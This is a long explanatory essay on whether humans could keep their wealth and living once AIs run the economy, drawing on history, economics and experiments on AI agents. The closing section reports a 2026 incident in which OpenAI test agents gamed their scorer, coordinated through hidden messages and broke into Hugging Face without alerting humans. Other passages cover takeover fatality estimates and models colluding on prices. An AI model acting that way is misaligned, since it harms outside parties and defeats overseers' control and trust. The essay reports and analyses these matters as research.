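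Under Soares's post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, first estimated a 50 percent chance that AIs which seized power against human wishes would kill more than 99 percent of people. He later lowered this to about 20 percent, with a 40 percent chance that they would kill more than half. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) likewise predicts many deaths but describes outright extinction as unlikely. Greenblatt calls his figures very rough, and they rest partly on speculation about how AIs might reason about other civilisations.

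These estimates are about survival, but AIs could keep everyone alive while taking everything people owned. If an AI cared slightly about the woman with the plot, and a small room and manufactured food for her cost 0.1 a year, it could take the plot, keep her alive, and save 9.9 of the 10 it now pays her in rent. She would keep the plot only if the AI also valued her ownership of it at 10 a year or more.

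## Could humans lose their wealth while the law stays in force?

The woman could end up poor even if nobody takes her plot and the courts enforce every deed and contract, because her deed doesn't determine what tax she owes, what her rent will buy, or who writes the rules about how she may use the land.

Three kinds of loss are easy to confuse. People lose *rank* when their share of the world's wealth shrinks, even if they live better than before. They lose their *living* when their income no longer covers food, housing and energy. They may also lose their lives. Hanson predicts a comfortable but not central place for humans, so he already expects them to lose rank. Only the other two losses would count against his prediction.

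### How owners lose money without a theft

If a government took all land rent in tax, a human landowner would keep her deed but lose the income. AI landowners would pay the same rate, so the law would not single out humans. But suppose that all land together earns 100 a year, that humans own 5 percent of it, and that the government spends the revenue on research only AIs can use. The AIs would pay 95 in tax and get 100 back in research, so they would gain 5 a year, as much as if they had seized all the land humans own.

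Rules about land use can do similar damage. In 1926 the US Supreme Court upheld a zoning plan in the village of Euclid, Ohio. Ambler Realty, which owned land there, said it was worth about $10,000 an acre for industry and no more than $2,500 for houses. The village did not have to pay the company anything.

Parliament did this on a much larger scale in England, passing more than 5,000 enclosure acts between 1604 and 1914. The acts turned about a fifth of the country from open fields and commons into private farms. A bill usually needed the support of people who owned at least three-quarters of the land affected, so a few large owners could outvote a whole village. Families who had grazed a cow on the common by custom, without a legal right, usually got nothing. Smallholders received a plot, but many sold it because they couldn't afford to fence it.

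In an online debate about AI, one participant used the enclosure of England's common land to argue that AIs could ruin most people within the existing rules, through lobbying, small print and manipulative advertising. Another answered that enclosure probably helped England grow more food, and that living standards later rose for every class. Both can be right, but the villagers' descendants gained mainly because employers needed their labor, which would not help people who had no labor to sell.

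Shareholders can lose wealth when a company sells new shares for less than they are worth. Suppose a company is worth 1,000 and has 100 shares, and a man owns ten, worth 100. Its AI directors sell 100 new shares to their associates at 2 each. The company is now worth 1,200 and has 200 shares, so his ten are worth 60. In 2005 Facebook issued new shares that cut the stake of its co-founder Eduardo Saverin from about a third to under a tenth. He sued, and the company settled. To recover the loss, a human shareholder in a company run by AIs would need to notice the sale and persuade a court that it was unfair.

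Inflation hurts people whose income is a fixed sum of money. A dollar cost 4.2 marks in 1914 and 4.2 trillion in November 1923, and for most of that time German courts held that debts could be repaid at face value, however little the mark was worth. Borrowers could therefore repay a mortgage for the price of a stamp. A 1925 law restored a quarter of the value of many mortgages and much less of most government bonds.

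People who can't judge investments also have to trust whoever manages their money. The Osage of Oklahoma became very rich in the 1920s because they had kept the rights to the oil under their reservation. Congress required many of them to have guardians, and local courts appointed white lawyers and businessmen, some of whom stole from their wards. In 1924 the government accused about two dozen guardians of corruption, and they settled out of court.

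Some Osage were also murdered for their shares of the oil income, which white relatives could inherit. At least two dozen people were murdered in all. Congress narrowed the inheritance rule in 1925. The Osage kept their oil rights throughout, but the law that protected those rights also made the murders profitable.

### Getting richer and falling behind

Even with honest managers and no new taxes, owners can fall behind because they spend part of their returns on living. Suppose the economy grows 30 percent a year, and an investor who reinvests everything earns the same. If humans spend 5 of those 30 points on living, their wealth grows 25 percent a year. If the prices of essentials such as food, housing and energy rise 28 percent a year, that wealth buys less of them each year.

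| After | Human wealth, as a multiple of the start | Share of the economy, compared with the start | Essentials that the same share of wealth buys, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9 times | 68 percent | 79 percent |
| 20 years | 87 times | 46 percent | 62 percent |
| 30 years | 808 times | 31 percent | 49 percent |

After ten years humans are nine times richer but have lost about a third of their relative position. That would have been their only loss if the prices of essentials had stayed the same. Because those prices rise 28 percent a year, humans' spending buys about a fifth less food and housing than it did at the start.

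To keep the same food and housing, a person would have to spend more than 5 points. If she started with 100 and needed 5 in the first year, she would run out of money in the thirty-third year. If she started with 300, she would never run out, because she could cover the same needs with less than 2 points of her return, the gap between 30 and 28. The dividing line in this example is wealth of 50 times a year's needs, so someone who needs $30,000 a year would have to own $1.5 million.

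Prices might well rise that fast for anything that takes a lot of land. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5 percent and expect it to stay low for a long time. Rents could still rise quickly. If land kept a constant share of an economy growing 30 percent a year, and nobody could make more land, the average rent per acre would also rise 30 percent a year. If rents rose 28 percent a year instead, a 5 percent share would fall to 4.3 percent over ten years.

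Better technology would help. If AIs learned to grow the same food on a tenth of the land, that would cancel about nine years of such increases in the cost of the land needed for each meal. Rising rents would not harm the woman who owns her plot, but they would hurt a tenant who lives on savings.

### Who would own the machines?

So far the example treats humans as one owner, but some people own far more than others. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, the podcaster, think he was wrong about the past. More hammers are of little use without more hands to hold them, so when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can work without people, extra capital no longer needs extra workers, so they expect Piketty to be right from then on.

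About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall. The richest 1 percent own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, and the poorer half own 1 percent. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their homes, which are unlikely to gain much value from automation. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of Montana pasture, so most of its price is for the building and the neighbourhood, which are of no use to a robot factory. The fastest-growing companies may also be closed to ordinary savers. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to about 19 percent now.

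Trammell and Patel conclude that, without heavy redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to those of their heirs who save the most. A family that spent its fortune could hardly ever recover, because nobody could earn a new one by working. Even if no AI owned anything, most humans could lose their living while a few humans kept the machines.

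They propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, which would need countries to cooperate. At returns of 5 percent a year, an investor who sends all new investment to a low-tax country needs about a decade to hold twice as much there as in the high-tax one. At returns of 100 percent, it would take a year.

Albrecht (2026) replied to the essay in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputing its claims that labor's share of income will fall to zero and that a global progressive capital tax is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Trammell and Patel later added that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, could spread income without discouraging saving, but would still let ownership of capital concentrate completely. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dos Capital* that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them false or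 absurd.

One such assumption is that the owners will be human. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that the Industrial Revolution created new kinds of capital, such as factories, which grew much faster than land. Industrialists overtook the landowners, who had begun with most of the wealth and political control. Humans might likewise own nearly all of today's assets but few of the ones that matter later, such as computing power or AI systems themselves. A fund that bought a share of everything would be a good defence only if small investors could buy into new companies early, and the growth of private firms suggests they may not be able to.

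AIs would first have to acquire some capital, though, and competition from cheap copies might keep them from saving any. In that case, any share of wealth that human owners lost would go mainly to other humans.

### Why would the state still side with human owners?

Taxes, land rules and company law all depend on who controls the government. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose that control without any AI rebelling. Economies and governments now serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but the paper treats their need for human labor as the more important reason. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to educate its citizens and listen to them. That reason would disappear if AIs did those jobs and taxes on AI companies funded the state.

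Competition would speed this up, because a company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Successful companies could also use their profits to lobby against rules that protected human workers. Kulveit and colleagues think even a concerned public might fail to stop this, because the changes in business, politics and culture would reinforce one another.

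They distinguish two results. In *relative disempowerment*, humans remain prosperous, perhaps through shares or government payments, but have less and less control over the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, humans struggle to meet basic needs, either because AIs bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials, or because companies stop making what people need.

Companies would not stop serving humans just because humans were a small part of the market. If the economy grew a thousandfold and humans spent a thousandth of its income, they would spend as much as the whole world does today. The price of what they needed and the rules they lived under would matter much more than their share of spending. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while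 people still had useful work to do, governments would continue to depend on them.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation. They suggest that political power may come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. A society might therefore deliberately give ordinary people enough power to demand a say in the laws, just as people go to the gym when their jobs no longer keep them fit.

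A critic commenting under the essay, apparently Kulveit, replied that AI-run states would have little to fear from biological weapons, which kill people but not data centers. If such threats did work, the state would have a reason to want fewer people around. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because the threats would either give people no leverage over AIs or put human lives at risk.

Kulveit returned to the subject in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what people can. He objects that most economic models assume secure property. In practice, a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or company, and it holds because the state is willing and able to use force. Anyone who assumes that ownership will continue is therefore also assuming something about who will govern.

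He also questions the assumption that people know what they want and can look after their own interests. Parents can change a five-year-old's wishes by pointing out consequences or offering something new, and an adult could easily cheat the child in a trade. The law therefore gives children extra protection. Humans dealing with far more capable AIs might need similar protection, which a market based only on freedom of contract would not provide.

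When a commenter asked which models fail in this way, Kulveit gave Trammell and Patel's essay as one of two examples and estimated about a 1% chance that its central assumptions hold. This is a little unfair, since Trammell and Patel say they are only exploring what follows if Piketty's model applies, and they discuss robot armies and the survival of democracy. But his objection applies to anyone who uses the essay as a forecast.

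### Would AIs vote for a tax that humans couldn't pay?

In another online exchange, about who would set the taxes, one participant doubted that a political system with 8 billion useless humans and 8 trillion working AIs would let the humans keep their savings. The AIs could vote for taxes on land, or even on atoms, too high for humans to pay. The owner of a city flat with room for several hundred server racks would owe tax as if the racks were there.

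The other participant advised people to buy shares in a broad fund, whose value would rise faster than the tax. He also applied the precedent argument to taxes, since AIs that taxed humans into ruin might be next. In his view, secure property is an equilibrium when nobody knows who will be powerful later, as long as agents dislike risk or gain from investment, trade and specialisation. He added that people even tolerate groups like the Amish. (The Amish, though, also farm, build furniture and vote.)

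Risk aversion can be a strong reason for AIs to protect one another's property. Suppose an AI owns 100 and, without secure property, would have an even chance of ending up with 190 or 10. An AI that cared about proportional gains and losses would value that gamble at only about 44, because 190 is about 4.4 times as much and 10 is about 4.4 times less. It would therefore give up more than half of its wealth for security. But, as in Vanderschraaf's game, risk aversion gives AIs no reason to protect someone they know will always be weak.

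The sceptic compared humans to pensioners. Young people could vote to take old people's savings but don't, because they expect to grow old, they care about their parents, and the old are hard to overthrow. He thought only the last reason might apply between AIs and humans. Assadi would disagree about the first, since he expects AIs to become obsolete and live on their savings. A tax on everyone's savings would hurt those AIs as much as it hurt humans, so they would probably vote against it.

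The vote would therefore depend on what the typical AI voter owned. AIs with savings would have reason to side with human owners. AIs that earned just enough to pay for their electricity would have nothing to lose from a tax on wealth, and they could cast a great many votes if each copy had one.

### What became of Britain's landed families?

Britain's aristocracy is the usual example of owners who lost their power peacefully and stayed comfortable. According to Jones, estates of more than 10,000 acres covered a quarter of England by the 1870s. Cheap grain and meat from the Americas then cut farm incomes. The top rate of death duties, the tax on what people leave when they die, rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1919 and about 80 percent by 1950. At 80 percent, an estate of £5 million shrinks to £200,000 after two deaths. *England Changing Hands* reports an estimate that a quarter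 of the land in England and Wales, some 6 to 8 million acres, changed owners between 1918 and 1921, but describes the figure as doubtful.

The historian Lawrence Stone, reviewing David Cannadine's history of the aristocracy, described this as the financial ruin of the class (London Review of Books' *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*). But *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), a later study using the official records of what hereditary peers left when they died, finds that their wealth did not fall during the farming slump of the late nineteenth century, and that serious decline began only with the Second World War. Their fortunes were recovering by the 1980s and eventually reached Victorian levels after inflation, though not relative to the rest of the economy.

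These records leave out most land and money held in family trusts, so they probably understate what the families kept. When the tenth Duke of Devonshire died in 1950, his heirs owed death duty at 80 percent. They sold tens of thousands of acres and gave up Hardwick Hall, one of their great houses, but the family still lives at Chatsworth.

So most peers lost rank but not their living, and on this point the example supports Hanson. But they had advantages that humans living only on what they own might not have among AIs. Peers could take jobs, and some married into rich industrial families. The House of Lords could block most laws until 1911. The men who taxed the peers came from the same schools and regiments, and for their own benefit they kept the property law that also protected what the peers had left.

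Landlords did much worse in Ireland, where they lost control of the state altogether. A review of Cannadine's book in The New York Review of Books says they were expropriated, though many sold to their tenants at prices the British government subsidised. After 1923 the new Irish state forced the remaining landlords to sell. Arsonists burned nearly 300 country houses during the fighting of the early 1920s.

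### Living on oil

Citizens of oil-rich states are another example of people who can live well on what they own. A government that sells oil needs its citizens' work and taxes less than other governments do, so oil states give some idea of what would happen if AI could replace workers. *by default capital will matter more than ever after agi* argues that such AI would weaken a society's reasons to care about its people while making those already in power more effective and harder to remove.

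Norway's oil fund holds about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, and voters choose the governments that decide how much of it to spend. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. Equatorial Guinea found large amounts of oil in the 1990s under a president who had ruled since 1979 and whose family controls the army. It became one of the richest countries per person in Africa, but more than half of its people are still poor.

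Even voters can't always hold a government to its promises. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut it from about $2,050 to about $1,020, and the state's highest court ruled that the formula in the law did not oblige the state to pay more. Alaskans could still elect somebody else. But in a state where AIs held most of the votes, people who depended on a dividend for food could lose their livelihood in the same way.

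The Gulf states look most like Hanson's retirement country. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, while many citizens live well on oil income, often through government jobs. The ruling families command the police and can deport any worker who causes trouble. They need help against stronger neighbours, though. Iraq took over Kuwait in 1990, and Kuwait's rulers got it back the next year because an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out.

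In an economy run by AIs, the workers might also be the soldiers and police. In a similar arrangement, the sultans of medieval Egypt bought boys as slaves and trained them as cavalry, known as Mamluks. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan, and they ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. They kept the old system of land revenues but shared the income among themselves.

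## How do present AI agents treat people who are outside their group or weaker in a trade?

Today's AI agents don't command an army as the Mamluks did, but they already shop, haggle, screen job applicants and occasionally work together in groups of hundreds. Researchers can observe how these agents treat outsiders and how people fare when a weaker agent bargains for them.

These observations may not predict how AIs would behave in an economy they ran for themselves. Developers train agents on human writing and then to be helpful, so an agent that shares fairly may be imitating people or doing what its developer rewarded. Present agents also own nothing and mostly act for people, so tests can show their initial habits, but not whether those habits would last once agents had their own savings and expected to become obsolete.

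### Do models prefer one another's work?

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favour sellers who use a language model. They took 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a description written by a person. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each wrote another description of every item. The same five models then recommended one of the two versions. They saw every pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. Thirteen research assistants, about six for each category, also judged pairs without knowing who had written which description.

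| Who wrote the AI version | Category | Models preferred the AI version | People preferred the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% |

People clearly chose the models' product adverts less often than the models did, so better writing alone doesn't explain the models' choices. The gap was smaller for papers, and there was none for GPT-3.5's film summaries. With only six human judges, the comparison is rough. The judges could also answer that they had no preference, which may make the last two columns a little harder to compare. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may choose differently.

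Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to test whether each model favoured its own prose in particular. On average, a model chose its own text about 2 percentage points more often than its general taste would predict, which could easily be chance. A difference of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. By contrast, every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time.

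A preference for AI prose that all models share bears on the exclusion argument because it divides AIs from people. If each model favoured only its own prose, models from rival companies would be outsiders to one another too. A person can get around the shared preference by asking a model to write her advert. Laurito and colleagues call the price of this help a "gate tax", which some people couldn't afford. They also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents do much of the trading and gradually push human traders aside.

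The models in this test did not know who had written each passage, so they were responding to style. Models tend to prefer the same passage when it is labeled as written by a human, and this preference is stronger in models than in human readers. So the test doesn't show that models try to benefit AIs.

Xu, Li and Jiang's *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* found that models screening job applications preferred résumés they had written. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the screener were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who had written their own résumés. Żatuchin did not find this favouritism in the adverts. He cites other work in which rewriting two answers in the same style cut such self-preference by a third to a half, so style may also explain much of the hiring bias. TRAILS's *AI Hiring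 Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, a news item from the institute where Xu works, reports that employers have practical ways to reduce the bias.

A person who lives off her property doesn't need to reach a shortlist. But if the banks, insurers and tenants she writes to use models to read her letters, she could lose out to someone who uses a model to write theirs.

### Sharing points with humans

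In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested 77 models for group loyalty by asking them to finish sentences such as one beginning "We are". Nearly all of the base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, favoured their own group and disparaged others, much as people do. Only some of the models with assistant training did so. The base models' bias is roughly what one would expect from programs that imitate human writing, which is full of praise for "us" and complaints about "them".

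Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested how agents act on such loyalties. They adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people who have just joined a meaningless group divide points between other people. They split 64 agents into two groups and asked each agent to choose one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients.

Suppose the first option gives one recipient 14 points and the other 2, the next gives them 13 and 3, and so on to 2 and 14. The middle option gives each of them 8. An agent that doesn't care who the recipients are should choose something near the middle. An agent that keeps giving 11 to a member of its own group and 5 to an outsider is favouring its group. Wang and colleagues used three versions, in which each extra point for an agent's own side took half a point, one point or two points from the other side.

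The agents favoured their own group in all three versions, although membership meant nothing. When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the favouritism disappeared. They went back to the middle options, as they did when both recipients came from the same group.

So the favouritism vanished when the agents dealt with humans, where, according to the exclusion argument, it should be strongest. Wang and colleagues infer that models have learned a special norm of fairness towards humans, which holds back their usual bias. But the bias could return when the agents doubted that the other side was really human.

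In an automated economy, an AI that would be fair to a person it recognised might often not realise that a person was involved. A human shareholder would appear to most AIs as an account number, and her orders might arrive through a program. The agents in the experiment also had no reason to be unfair, since they were dividing worthless points between two others. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what an AI would do if fairness cost it 10 a year in rent.

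### Giving to someone who can't repay

The *dictator game* comes closer to that situation. One player receives some money and decides how much to give a second player, who can neither refuse nor retaliate, like the inactive recipient in Vanderschraaf's game. People give a little over a quarter on average, though a purely selfish player would give nothing. When Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had GPT-4 play in 2024, it usually gave about half.

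This is weak evidence that AI agents are not naturally greedy. The money was imaginary, and the game is so well known that GPT-4's training data will have included many accounts of it, along with comments on how a decent person should play. GPT-4 may have been repeating an answer it had learned.

Anthropic ran a more natural test in 2025, when it let its model Claude manage a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Customers talked Claude into discounts, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube, so people with nothing to trade could do well by persuading it. It refused requests for sensitive goods and for instructions on making harmful substances. The shop lost money. But the money was Anthropic's rather than Claude's, and a company that wanted to make a profit would try to train its model to be less generous.

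Another study of what models say about the weak, *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), compared models' answers about animals with people's. The models were less likely than people to say outright that animals matter less. But in dilemmas about whom to rescue, they more strongly preferred saving one human over several animals. That preference disappeared when the humans and animals had the same cognitive capacity.

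If the models favoured humans over animals because humans have greater mental ability, a far more capable AI that applied the same standard to itself might put AIs above humans. No model in the experiment drew that conclusion, and answers to a questionnaire may not match how models behave.

### Did people notice that they had the weaker agent?

Even if no AI tries to rob a person, she may lose money because the other side's agent bargains better than hers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of its employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each then had an agent with $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted adverts, haggled and closed deals on an office messaging system without consulting the employees. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth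 just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to swap the goods.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market with the same people and goods. In two of the four versions, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent was equally likely to run on Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Nobody knew which model their agent ran on.

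- People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent.
- For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less.
- An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65. A Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The average price was about $20, so having a weaker agent cost a seller around 13 percent. If the woman with the plot lost the same proportion on her rent, she would receive about 8.70 a year instead of 10, even if nobody threatened or defrauded her. The gap between her agent and her tenant's could also be much larger than the gap between two models from the same company.

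The employees hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku deals. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and gave Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had an Opus agent in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other, 17 preferred the Opus agent's results and 11 preferred the Haiku agent's. If they had all chosen by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would have come up about a third of the time.

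People also couldn't make up for a weak agent by telling it to be tough. Some asked their agents to haggle hard and others asked them to be nice, but Anthropic found no significant difference in the results after accounting for the tough sellers' higher starting prices. This supports Kulveit's case for extra legal protection, because people who don't know they got a bad deal won't complain or look for a better agent.

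The participants were volunteers from one company trading household goods with colleagues, and 46 percent of those asked said they would pay for such a service. Each Opus agent was trying to get a good price for its own client rather than working with the others against anyone, and humans were on both sides of every deal. An AI that kept the profits would have a different reason to bargain hard.

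One agent did buy something for itself, after the employee it represented said it could spend up to $5 on a gift for Claude. It chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. The seller's agent, also Claude, expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". Anthropic keeps the balls in its office on Claude's behalf. This may be as close as any AI has come to owning something, and it depends entirely on Anthropic's goodwill.

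*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, is a simulated market in which some agents act for customers and others for businesses. The customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay. Microsoft invented the customers and businesses so that it could calculate how well off everyone would be if every customer found the best match. The best models came close to that result, but only when search worked perfectly. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as making a better offer.

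In such a market, a good restaurant with a slow agent would lose customers to a worse one that replied sooner. Human owners who insisted on approving each offer themselves might suffer most, because they would nearly always reply last.

### Cooperation that leaves someone out

The retirement argument depends on AIs learning to keep rules among themselves. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested whether agents could do this well enough to avoid exhausting a shared resource. Five agents fished a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. The fish they left each month doubled, up to that limit. Together they could catch 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If each caught 12, the lake would hold 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the fish would run out in the third.

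Most of the 15 models the researchers tested fished the lake empty. Even the best kept the fish from running out for a year in little more than half of its runs. The agents did better when prompted to ask what would happen if everyone fished as they did. The results are old for this field, and current models would probably do better. But only the five agents had any stake in the lake. Nobody lived on its shore or owned a fishing right without using it, so even perfect cooperation would not have shown that the agents took outsiders into account.

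Agents are better at settling on conventions. In an experiment published in 2025 by Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues, agents from a larger group were paired up, and each pair scored if both agents picked the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet the whole group came to use a single name without anyone proposing it. The researchers then added agents that always picked the same alternative name. With some models, a few percent of such agents were enough to change the whole group's choice, while with others it took a majority.

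Inherited property law could be a focal point for AIs in much the same way. The experiment suggests that AIs might keep to a convention without anyone enforcing it, and that a small, determined group might be able to shift them to another. It can't show whether AIs would keep or abandon a convention of respecting human property, because nobody lost anything when the name changed.

A third simulation did include outsiders, in the form of customers. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. The agents had no instruction to collude and no way to talk to each other, but they soon charged more than competing firms normally would, and earned more as a result. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on how much prices and profits rose. The agents' restraint towards each other came at the expense of the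 customers, whom the simulation represented only as a formula for how sales fall when prices rise.

The single-buyer rule that Kades describes had much the same effect on Indian sellers. The agents were instructed to earn long-run profits, and they did so by charging high prices. They don't seem to have disliked their customers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known case of agents cooperating in a way that harmed an outsider was a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another, and some went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for thousands of organisations.

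OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), finds that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the group as a sprawling hierarchy, in which one agent handed its work to a successor that then assigned jobs to the others.

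About 60 percent of the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and about 30 percent were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' earlier attempts. Most were not after anything that belonged to Hugging Face as such.

The agents treated one another generously. They shared what they had found even when it couldn't help with their own task, and METR saw no sign of agents living off the others' work. They rarely swapped favours explicitly. Some agents risked failing their own task, or ended their run early, so that the others could learn from the result. A few did this under pressure. When one agent was reluctant to run an experiment it had promised, another urged it to honour the commitment because the information could save hundreds.

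The agents showed much less concern for Hugging Face. Many wrote in their reasoning that the company was outside their task, and some asked whether the attack was ethical. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part and another that avoided disrupting the company's machines but kept using access it had no right to. Agents considered alerting a human in only three to six of about 1,300 records, and none did so.

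The exclusion argument predicts this pattern. The pattern also raises a difficulty for Assadi, because fear of a bad precedent would do less to restrain agents that would sacrifice their own prospects for other AIs.

The agents' cooperation was also clumsy, as Assadi expects. They overwrote one another's work and raised false alarms. One proposed a step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages to prove who had sent them. They were able to act together against a third party without inspecting one another's minds, which they couldn't do.

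METR's findings have limits. The researchers had to rely on often unreliable AI tools to read most of the records. They studied only agents that had found the messages, so nobody knows what the rest of the tens of thousands of agents would have done. Nearly all the activity came from one unreleased model that OpenAI itself calls highly persistent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the three researchers, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5 percent. The agents were also taking a hacking test, which may have made breaking in seem more normal than it would to an agent running a shop.

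Barnett could also reply that these agents had no lawful way to get what they wanted and nothing for a court to take. An agent's run ended when it handed in its answer, so it had no later dealings to protect. A purely selfish agent in that position would have had no reason to spare Hugging Face, but it would have had no reason to help its peers either. The agents' concern for one another must have come from something other than self-interest, probably their training, and it mostly did not extend beyond other AIs.

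In one clear exception, an agent that was considering emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access first asked the other agents whether they agreed. One vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. The agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment also became fair once they were told that the other side was human. One veto is very little evidence, but both cases suggest that present agents take more care when they have a particular person in mind than when they are dealing with a company's computers.
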